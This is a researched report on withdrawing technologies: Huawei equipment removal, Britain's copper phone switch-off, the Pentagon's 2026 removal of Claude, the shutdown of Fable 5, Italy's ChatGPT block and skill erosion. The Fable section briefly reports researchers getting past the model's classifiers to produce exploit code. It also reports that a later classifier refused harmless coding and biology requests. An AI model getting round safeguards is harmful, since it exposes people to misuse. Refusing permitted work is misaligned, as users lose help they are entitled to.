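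The programme also requires carriers to prove that they destroyed the equipment. After a carrier certifies that it has finished, inspectors visit to confirm that it did so and spent the money properly, and the carrier must keep its records for at least ten years, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026). A broadband provider in Utah admitted that it could not confirm it had destroyed its equipment properly and paid $11,000 to settle the matter, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC has also proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications, a New York carrier, for refusing to let inspectors into two of its premises.

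### Britain and the European Union

Huawei was much more important in Britain than in America. BT, the former state telephone monopoly, had used Huawei's equipment since the mid-2000s, and from 2010 British security officials oversaw a centre that examined the company's products for flaws. In January 2020 the government decided it could manage the risk by barring Huawei from the core of 5G networks and limiting it to 35 per cent of the rest.

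The policy lasted less than six months. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for products built with unfamiliar substitutes. In July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment at the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they had.

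That July, executives from BT and Vodafone told a parliamentary committee that they needed at least five years, and preferably seven, to remove the equipment. They said a faster removal would leave customers in some places without a signal while engineers worked on the masts. The government gave them seven and a half years, which let them replace much of the equipment when they would have upgraded it anyway, as American drivers had done with cars that ran on leaded petrol.

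Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the restrictions announced in January and July would together cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. Operators had to pay, and BT put its own cost at about £500 million. The British total for national networks was less than America was spending on a few dozen rural ones, partly because it was a forecast of only the extra cost over normal investment. The American programme pays for whole replacement networks, including equipment that carriers would eventually have had to renew at their own expense. The British order also covered less, because it let operators keep Huawei's 2G, 3G and 4G radios. In practice, operators had to remove many of those too, since early 5G relied on 4G equipment from the same maker.

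The government then issued legally binding directions in October 2022. It gave operators until December 2023, instead of January, to remove Huawei equipment from the network core, because the pandemic had disrupted supplies. BT still missed the new deadline for a small part of its older services. The deadline for removing Huawei from 5G networks remained the end of 2027.

The European Union began by publishing recommended security measures for 5G in January 2020, leaving each country to decide what to do about suppliers it considered risky. By mid-2023 only ten of the 27 members had used their powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers. Germany, where Huawei had a large share of the market, agreed with its operators in 2024 that they would remove Chinese components from the 5G core by the end of 2026. The operators have until the end of 2029 to replace the Chinese software that manages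 the rest of the network.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed making removal compulsory. Once the EU had listed a supplier as high-risk, mobile operators would have 36 months to remove its products from the key parts of their networks. Deadlines for fixed and satellite networks would follow. The plan needed approval from the European Parliament and national governments, and unlike the American program, it offered operators no reimbursement. Three years is less than half the time Britain allowed, and operators in many countries would be ordering from Ericsson, Nokia and a few smaller suppliers at the same time. American carriers had trouble getting parts and crews, which suggests that some European operators would miss the deadline even if they had the money.

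### Britain's copper phone lines

Britain is also closing its old telephone network, which carries calls as electrical signals over copper wires. BT made the decision itself and planned to finish by the end of 2025. The equipment is decades old, spare parts are scarce and the engineers who understand it are retiring. The change is still compulsory for households, because the old service will end whether or not they want a new one.

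The replacement sends calls over a broadband connection, and most people notice only that the phone now plugs into the router. Few customers had ever thought about the power that the copper line carried from the telephone exchange, which kept a simple corded phone working in a power cut. A digital phone stops working when the router loses power, unless the household has a battery. Ofcom, the telecom regulator, requires phone companies to give customers who depend on their landline a way to reach the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut.

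That weakness became obvious in the winter of 2021–22, when storms cut power for days in parts of the country. BT paused the changeover in March 2022, admitted it had moved too early, and resumed it in 2023.

Telecare alarms were a more dangerous dependency. Some 1.8 million people in Britain use them, most of them elderly, ill or disabled. When the user presses a button on a pendant, a base unit in the home dials a monitoring centre and identifies itself with a series of audible tones. A member of staff then speaks to the user through a loudspeaker. A digital line breaks sound into packets of data, which can distort the tones or change their timing. People can still talk easily over such a line, but an old alarm may fail to get its message through, so a successful phone call doesn't show that the alarm works.

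In late 2023 the government learned of serious incidents in which alarms had failed after Virgin Media, another large provider, moved customers to digital lines. In December ministers persuaded the main phone companies to stop moving customers without their consent. The companies also promised not to switch any telecare user without confirming that the alarm would work afterwards. In May 2024 BT postponed the end of the copper service to 31 January 2027. Ofcom investigated Virgin Media and fined it nearly £24 million in December 2025, partly for disconnecting vulnerable customers who had not responded to its messages. Frail customers may not reply because they are ill or confused, so a lack of response is a poor reason to disconnect them.

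To keep their promise, the companies had to know who had an alarm, but no complete list existed. A phone company knew who paid for each line but not what was plugged into it. Councils, housing associations and alarm companies knew many of the users but often didn't know which phone company served them, and some hesitated to share personal details because of data-protection law. Other people had bought alarms privately. Combining the records required a separate legal agreement with each of hundreds of organisations. Similarly, an AI provider that sells a model to a software company knows its customer but may not know which clinics or care homes use the product.

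Phone companies have since signed data-sharing agreements with councils and alarm providers, run publicity campaigns and sent engineers to test alarms in people's homes. Alarm companies are replacing old units with ones that work over digital or mobile connections. BT has also introduced exchange equipment for people who cannot yet switch. It imitates the old service over the same copper wire, so their phones and alarms keep working. BT intends to keep this service available until 2030.

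BT's revised date is now less than two months away. The people at greatest risk have old alarms that neither their phone company nor their council knows about. A letter asking them to report the alarm works only if they read it and realise it applies to them.

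## Removing Claude from the US military in 2026

In 2026 the US Defense Department removed Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, from its computer systems. The removal took about seven months, even though there was no physical equipment to remove and other companies sold similar models. Accounts differ on when it ended.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It became the first advanced AI model on the government's classified networks through a partnership with Palantir, a data company, and Amazon's cloud business. Staff there used it to search and summarise large amounts of intelligence. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

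Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

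The Pentagon held that the law and the armed forces should determine how the technology was used, and that no supplier should be able to veto military operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. The department also said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions. Ma (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic* that the dispute might therefore have been about how each side defined "surveillance" and "autonomous".

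On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label American officials normally apply to companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

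His order also required Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers told a court that this requirement contradicted the claim that the company was a security risk. The transition period is the same compromise regulators made over Huawei, whose equipment stayed in use until carriers could replace it.

### A deadline that moved

Civilian agencies acted within days. The personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the order, and by the end of the following week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models from its systems. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". In the Year 2000 programme, agencies had looked for dependencies before they changed anything.

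The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued instructions in early March. They covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News, and gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on defence work. A unit could ask to keep Claude for longer, but only for critical national security work with "no viable alternative", as Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported. The unit had to submit a plan for limiting the risk, and only Davies could approve it. The ozone treaty's essential-use exemptions had a similar test.

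In April Davies issued a nearly identical memo that restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained it and worked out how far the deadline had moved:

| Instruction | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement, 27 February | Six months | 27 August |
| Davies's first memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Davies's second memo, 2 April | 180 days | 29 September |

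The second memo no longer described Anthropic as an unacceptable supply-chain risk. A week earlier, a judge had blocked that designation but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The department probably reissued the order so that it would not depend on the designation.

Some contractors moved faster than the Pentagon. An investor in defence start-ups told Capital Brief that most of the start-ups worked on large defence contracts, interpreted the rules strictly and were already replacing Claude. Industry associations told the court that their members had used Claude to help make products they then sold to the government, and had no clear guidance on whether those products also had to be removed. Removing code that Claude wrote is harder than cancelling a subscription, because a company may have no record of which lines those are.

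### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked one designation, along with the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI while American forces were fighting Iran.

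Lin gave a final ruling on 27 August, largely in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond first. The Pentagon's only written justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government later conceded that Anthropic could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the formal designation to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

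On 25 September the Washington court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to designate a company that refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation, and rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had upheld.

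The two rulings concern different laws, so one does not cancel the other. Anthropic applied for a rehearing of the Washington case on 13 October. Seventeen former national security officials also asked the full court that month to rehear it. According to Vincent (2026), who covered their brief for the news site DefenseScoop, they argued that the September ruling applies nationwide, because Congress gave that court sole authority over such designations, and would let the Pentagon punish any contractor that fell out of favour. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

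Neither court ordered the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its own AI supplier, but she blocked the wider punishment. A customer needs little legal authority to stop using a model itself, but much more to make other people stop.

### What people had built on the model

Once Anthropic had delivered a finished Claude model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it could not see, alter or shut down what they ran. The Pentagon and its contractors therefore had to remove Claude themselves. Anthropic did, however, cut off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, overnight in June.

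Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another takes minutes, and cites a source close to Palantir who called the swap simple. The harder part was dealing with what people had built around Claude and what they had learned about it.

They had written prompts, the instructions given to a model, and linked them into workflows, or series of automated tasks. Some had also built agents that searched through large amounts of data. All of these can depend on how a particular model responds. Suppose an analyst has a workflow that uses Claude to pick out places and dates from field reports and pass them to a mapping program. A new model might write the dates in a different order, or add an explanatory sentence that the mapping program cannot read. The analyst then has to rewrite the prompt and test it on old reports whose answers are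 already known.

Palantir had the same problem on a larger scale. Its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, contained many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the software, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The company had good reason to do this quickly, because its Maven-related contracts with the Pentagon and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion.

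Replacing Claude required security approval as well as rebuilding. Before the military used a new version of Claude, the department and its cloud providers tested it with prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with those of people and earlier models. A rival's model and the systems rebuilt around it would have to pass similar checks. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who previously worked at the Pentagon, described software changes there as "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took many months. Vetting the supplier also takes time, and Anthropic's clearance for top-secret work had taken 18 months.

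People who had worked with Claude for months knew which questions it handled badly and which answers to check twice. No inventory would have listed this knowledge, and the most skilled users had the most to relearn when they changed models. Kahn worried that, early in the changeover, users would keep looking for Claude's errors while the new model made different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, until they had learned the replacement's faults.

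### Users who expected it back

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters that Claude was better than its rivals, in interviews Air Force Times published in March. One contractor complained that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this", but thought the change wasteful.

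Some employees were deliberately delaying the change, or "slow-rolling" it, because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, hoping that Anthropic and the government would settle before the six months were up. Others had already lost access. Some staff went back to searching large sets of data by hand in Excel, which everyone already knew but which was much slower, and developers lost a widely used programming tool. A senior official acknowledged the developers' frustration but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

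Delay made sense for anyone who thought the ban might not last. Contractors had to choose between moving fully to OpenAI, Google or xAI and removing Claude in a way that let them restore it quickly. The second option would save money if the dispute ended, but it meant keeping the old prompts and workflows and putting less effort into new ones. CFC users, by contrast, had known that the limits would only get tighter. The government gave its own staff reasons to doubt the order. Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic in March, and in April news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

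### Forecasts and outcome

Hegseth had promised a "seamless transition" within six months, but people closer to the work expected more trouble. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products being used in the war with Iran (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). Joe Saunders, head of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, expected certifying a replacement to take 12 to 18 months. In early June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

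Three months later Michael told reporters that the move off Anthropic on classified systems was about 90 per cent complete. All the work on Maven and with Palantir had moved "months ago", he said, and the rest would follow by the end of September (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He did not say whether the 90 per cent referred to systems, users or tasks. If it referred to systems, a small office's chat tool might count for as much as a missile-defence program.

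On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, and an official confirmed it. If that is right, the removal ended a little over five weeks after Hegseth's original deadline and within a week of the final one. Several sources told the BBC that the military had used Claude for intelligence work until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the BBC's reporting. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the department used Claude for such work through the Maven system.

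That is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim that Maven had moved months earlier. Palantir might have switched the main system while some units kept older workflows running, or one of the accounts may be wrong. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right. Michael was defending the policy while the department fought Anthropic in court, and the BBC's sources were anonymous.

Even if the later date is correct, the Pentagon finished much sooner than Saunders had forecast. As with some uses of CFCs, the deadline may have pushed people to find quicker solutions. The department may also have shortened its security checks. Vincent calls the migration "fast-tracked", which could mean that reviewers worked faster or that they tested less. Any errors they missed would appear later during use.

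Accounts of the replacements are mixed. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. An official at the same conference told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. Much of that gap came from the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, rather than the choice of model. The platform did not let the official build agents or connect the AI to an email inbox.

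### Why this removal was easier than others might be

The Pentagon could buy a substitute from several companies. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the blacklisting, and xAI had already accepted the department's terms. An order against AI in general would have ruled out these replacements. Before the ban, Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier, so the Pentagon did not have to overcome the maker's resistance to remove the model.

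Kahn described most military use of Claude in March as closer to a chatbot than to an agent. Claude sat on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. If it disappeared, an analyst could still read the original reports, though slowly. Some people did use agents, which developers were reluctant to lose and which would have been harder to replace with a spreadsheet. The war with Iran made the timing of the removal worse.

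The Pentagon has not published the cost of the removal, so nobody outside the government can work it out, and the $200 million agreement with Anthropic does not indicate it. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models "substantial" and said the military would also lose productivity, but gave no amount for either. Much of the expense would be staff time spent rewriting prompts and repeating tests, which an accounts department may never record separately.

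Michael came to see the original arrangement as a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute, because "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model". He gave the example of a supplier whose model falls behind its competitors, leaving soldiers with a worse tool than they could have had. The department now intends to keep several models in service, which has its own drawbacks. In February, users on classified networks had no second model that they knew and that security officials had approved, so most of the work of approving and learning a replacement began only after the order to remove the first.

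## AI models switched off overnight

The Pentagon needed about seven months to remove Claude, partly because the department ran copies that Anthropic could not reach. Most of Anthropic's customers use hosted models, which the company can cut off centrally. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two of these, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer worldwide within hours of receiving a government order. Three years earlier, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT across Italy after an order from a regulator there.

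### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released both models three days before. They shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Mythos 5, which was better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws, went only to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Fable 5 was for general use, so it also had classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

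Researchers at Amazon found a way round those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal means of halting AI systems, cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

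The department used export controls, which normally stop companies from sending sensitive goods abroad without a licence. Under the "deemed export" rule, the law firm Steptoe explains, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic.

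Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they used the models. A provider can estimate which country someone is in from their internet address, but a German engineer in Chicago may share an address with an American at the next desk. A program that calls the model automatically may be working for both of them. To comply at once, Anthropic had to cut off Americans too, although the order did not mention them.

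*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, reports that legal commentators called this the first use of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls had applied to chip shipments and transfers of trained parameters. The paper also notes that the provider cannot undo a withdrawal that the law requires. A foreign company could therefore lose a service through a dispute that involved neither it nor its government.

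### Two accounts of the danger

The order cited national security without giving details. Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law. It also argued that no leading developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

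Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that all of them could produce the exploit. If that is right, switching off Fable removed very little danger, but the company ran the test itself, after the order. Anthropic had also described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought the company had invited the order by describing its product as "a munition in every press release". Other critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic again after the Pentagon dispute.

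The models came back in stages:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The order arrives and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms, with cloud providers to follow |

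The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time.

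The product customers got back was slightly different. The new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports complaints that Fable also refused basic biology questions. Anyone who had tested a workflow on the original version would have had to retest it.

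*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. That request came before general release, when hardly anyone could have come to depend on the model.

### Three days is too short to become dependent

Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Most customers could go back to the model they had been using at the start of the week, and their prompts and checks for it still worked. Nobody seems to have measured how much work customers lost.

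Some customers still had to find out where they were using the models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that called either model. Some systems adopt a supplier's newest model automatically, so a company might have been using Fable without having decided to. The firm also warned that switching to another model could require new checks against contracts, data rules and industry regulations. The consultancy Gartner advised companies to decide for themselves which work could safely move to an older model, instead of accepting Anthropic's automatic choice.

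Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, but they had only three days to come to depend on it. In that time, few organisations could have retrained staff, dropped an older system or promised customers something that only Fable could do. The shutdown is good evidence that a provider can stop a hosted model in an evening, but it is weak evidence of what happens when people lose a model they have relied on for a year.

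OpenAI had a very different experience in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o and other older models with GPT-5. No government was involved. GPT-4o had been available for more than a year, and users protested. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes Altman admitting it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users "depended on" "in their workflows". Altman was also surprised by how attached some people had become to a particular model.

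### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a stop to ChatGPT. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI disabled the service for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April after addressing the regulator's concerns.

OpenAI blocked people by location, which is easier to determine than nationality but also easier to disguise. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other EU countries and found that Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's address, both jumped in Italy within days of the block. Many employers forbid these tools on work devices, so the block probably worked better in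 offices than in homes. A VPN would not have helped in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched its models off everywhere.

Economists could use Italy's block to estimate what ChatGPT contributed to people's work. Keen or skilled workers often adopt a new tool first, which makes it hard to separate the tool's effect from that of their enthusiasm or skill. In Italy everyone lost access at once, for reasons unrelated to their work.

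Kreitmeir and Raschky studied programmers through GitHub, a website where they store and share code and every public change has a time stamp. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Suppose 23 per cent of Italian programmers are active on a typical day before the block and 24 per cent after it, while activity in neighbouring countries rises from 23 to 26 per cent. Italy's rise is two percentage points smaller, so the estimated effect of the block is minus two points. This estimate is valid only if activity in Italy would have changed by the same amount as in its neighbours without the block.

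An April 2023 draft paper by economists reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. The figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download, by GitHub users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4 per cent of these users published a release, and the block cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity on GitHub did not change measurably, and releases recovered by the middle of the week. The economists thought programmers might have lost time finding a way round the block.

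*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) replaced the earlier draft. It covered many more programmers and no longer found an overall fall in output. *Beyond Code*, by Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), covered a longer period and did find an overall fall.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2024 study | Bonabi and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | More than 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal |
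| Period | Four working days before the block and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Main measure | Whether someone produced anything on a given day | Number of contributions each week |
| Overall effect | No significant change in output, but fewer reported problems resolved | Output down 6.4 per cent |
| Less experienced users | About 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days | Output down 15.2 per cent |

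The studies disagree about whether ChatGPT helped beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that it had been slowing them down because they could not spot the errors in its code. They cite a test in which ChatGPT answered 52 per cent of 517 programming questions incorrectly. Bonabi and colleagues think beginners relied on ChatGPT for skills they lacked, and found that these users had not fully recovered four weeks after it returned.

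The length of the study does not fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues got similar results when they looked at the first week alone. The difference in measures may matter more. When activity is counted in days, a beginner who makes one small change on each of four days counts as more active than one who makes ten changes in a single day, despite contributing less. Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted the newer half of accounts as less experienced, while Bonabi and colleagues counted only the newest quarter.

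The longer study also did not find that the loss grew or shrank steadily. Compared with the week before the block, Italian output was down 7.9 per cent in the first week, 2.9 in the second, 0.7 in the third and 7.4 in the fourth. The second and third figures are too small to distinguish from chance, and the fourth only barely passes a lenient test of statistical significance. The data therefore give little idea of how large the loss would have been in later weeks.

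Some programmers also had GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as people type and still worked in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages with and without Copilot support, which suggests that few people switched to it. VPN use would have made the measured loss smaller than the true one.

### Analysts, investors and a four-day diary

Financial analysts provide a closer comparison, because Italian and foreign analysts often follow the same company. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts during the block, and that accuracy fell. The drop in forecasts was larger among analysts whose earlier reports appeared to be written with AI's help. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, analysts became 10.9 per cent less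 likely to issue a forecast and issued forecasts 29 per cent less often.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that stock trading fell significantly during even ordinary ChatGPT outages, most of all in companies that had just published news. Some investors were evidently using ChatGPT to interpret the news. Those who waited for it to come back may have lost little, since they could still trade later.

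In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of AI in South Korea to do without it for four working days and to write in a diary whenever they wanted to use a chatbot. Here too, participants often waited. They postponed some tasks, abandoned others and accepted lower standards, such as sending a professor an email in imperfect English. One teacher worked overtime because finding materials took longer than expected. But several participants understood their work better or felt that it was more their own, and some found colleagues more helpful than the chatbot.

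Six of the ten participants were students, and one said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. People who would struggle most without AI are likely to avoid such studies. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had similar trouble with an experiment on programmers, some of whom declined because they "do not wish to work without AI", according to TBS Graduates' *The rise of AI-dependent developers could create a bigger problem*. Studies that depend on volunteers may therefore understate the disruption.

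Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do worse after losing AI than if they had never had it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people did worse and gave up more often after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with arithmetic or reading. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, and a modest benefit for less educated participants. However, its follow-up questions were about the problem participants had just worked on with AI, so participants could still use what the AI had told them.

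### From days to months

A short interruption can show which tasks stop immediately, who needs the most help and whether people have another tool ready. It is a much weaker guide to the total harm from a long one, because people can postpone work for a few days but not for months.

A hypothetical insurance office receives 1,000 claims a day. Its staff can process up to 1,100 a day with AI and 800 without it. A four-day outage leaves 800 claims waiting, which the staff clear in the eight working days after the AI returns. Over a whole month the office has processed every claim, so a monthly count would not show the outage. If the AI is gone for six months, or about 125 working days, the backlog reaches 25,000 claims and takes another year to clear.

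In practice the office would hire people, simplify its forms or buy another system long before then. Italian programmers had little reason to make such changes in four weeks, especially if they expected ChatGPT to return. Multiplying their losses to estimate the effects of a longer ban would therefore leave out both the growing backlog and the ways people would adapt.

The Italian figures are also an outdated guide to how much work AI does. ChatGPT was four months old when the Garante acted, and most programmers who used it copied code from a chat window. Many now give whole tasks to agents that write, run and test the code. Losing an agent for a month could leave a programmer with an unfinished program that nobody on the team has read.

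## What happens to human skill when automation is withdrawn

Italian programmers had used ChatGPT for at most four months when they lost access to it, hardly long enough to forget how to work without it. People who have relied on automation for years may have forgotten. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits.

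Designers automate the tasks they can and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But watching gives the operator no practice. An experienced operator can raise a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has only watched for some years may perform like the novice, and will have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than normal.

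Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor replacement. Written instructions help, but they cannot cover every fault, so operators have to fill the gaps. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skill. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there to stop them.

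She was thinking mostly of operators who have seconds or minutes to react. An organisation that has to withdraw an AI system may have weeks or months, so its staff can look things up and practise. The extra time helps people whose skills have faded more than those who never learned the work.

### An accounting firm loses its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Finnish accounting company. In interviews about automation, several accountants there mentioned that they were struggling with a task their old software used to do.

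The software kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as machinery and buildings. A company spreads the cost of an asset over several years, and in Finland the amount it writes off in its accounts can differ from the amount on its tax return. If a client buys a machine for €100,000 and writes off €20,000 a year in its accounts but €15,000 a year for tax, after three years the machine is worth €40,000 in the accounts and €55,000 in the tax records. Someone has to keep track of the €15,000 difference. With hundreds of assets and frequent changes in the law, tracking these differences by hand becomes hard.

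For seven years the accountants typed in prices and depreciation methods, and the software produced a completed tax form. (An earlier report on the firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), gives the period as over a decade.) In 2015 managers replaced the software and the main accounting system with a single product that lacked this function. They wanted simpler IT and did not know how much the accountants relied on the old program.

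The accountants now had to do the calculations in Excel. When the unit's head asked one of them where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software. The most damaging gap was a step the accountants did not know existed. The old program had automatically allocated the depreciation differences to the assets, and after the change nobody did. During planning, people had discussed leaving out a "luxury feature" without realising it was this one. Months later the tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match, and the firm had to bring in consultants from the old software's maker to trace the missing amounts.

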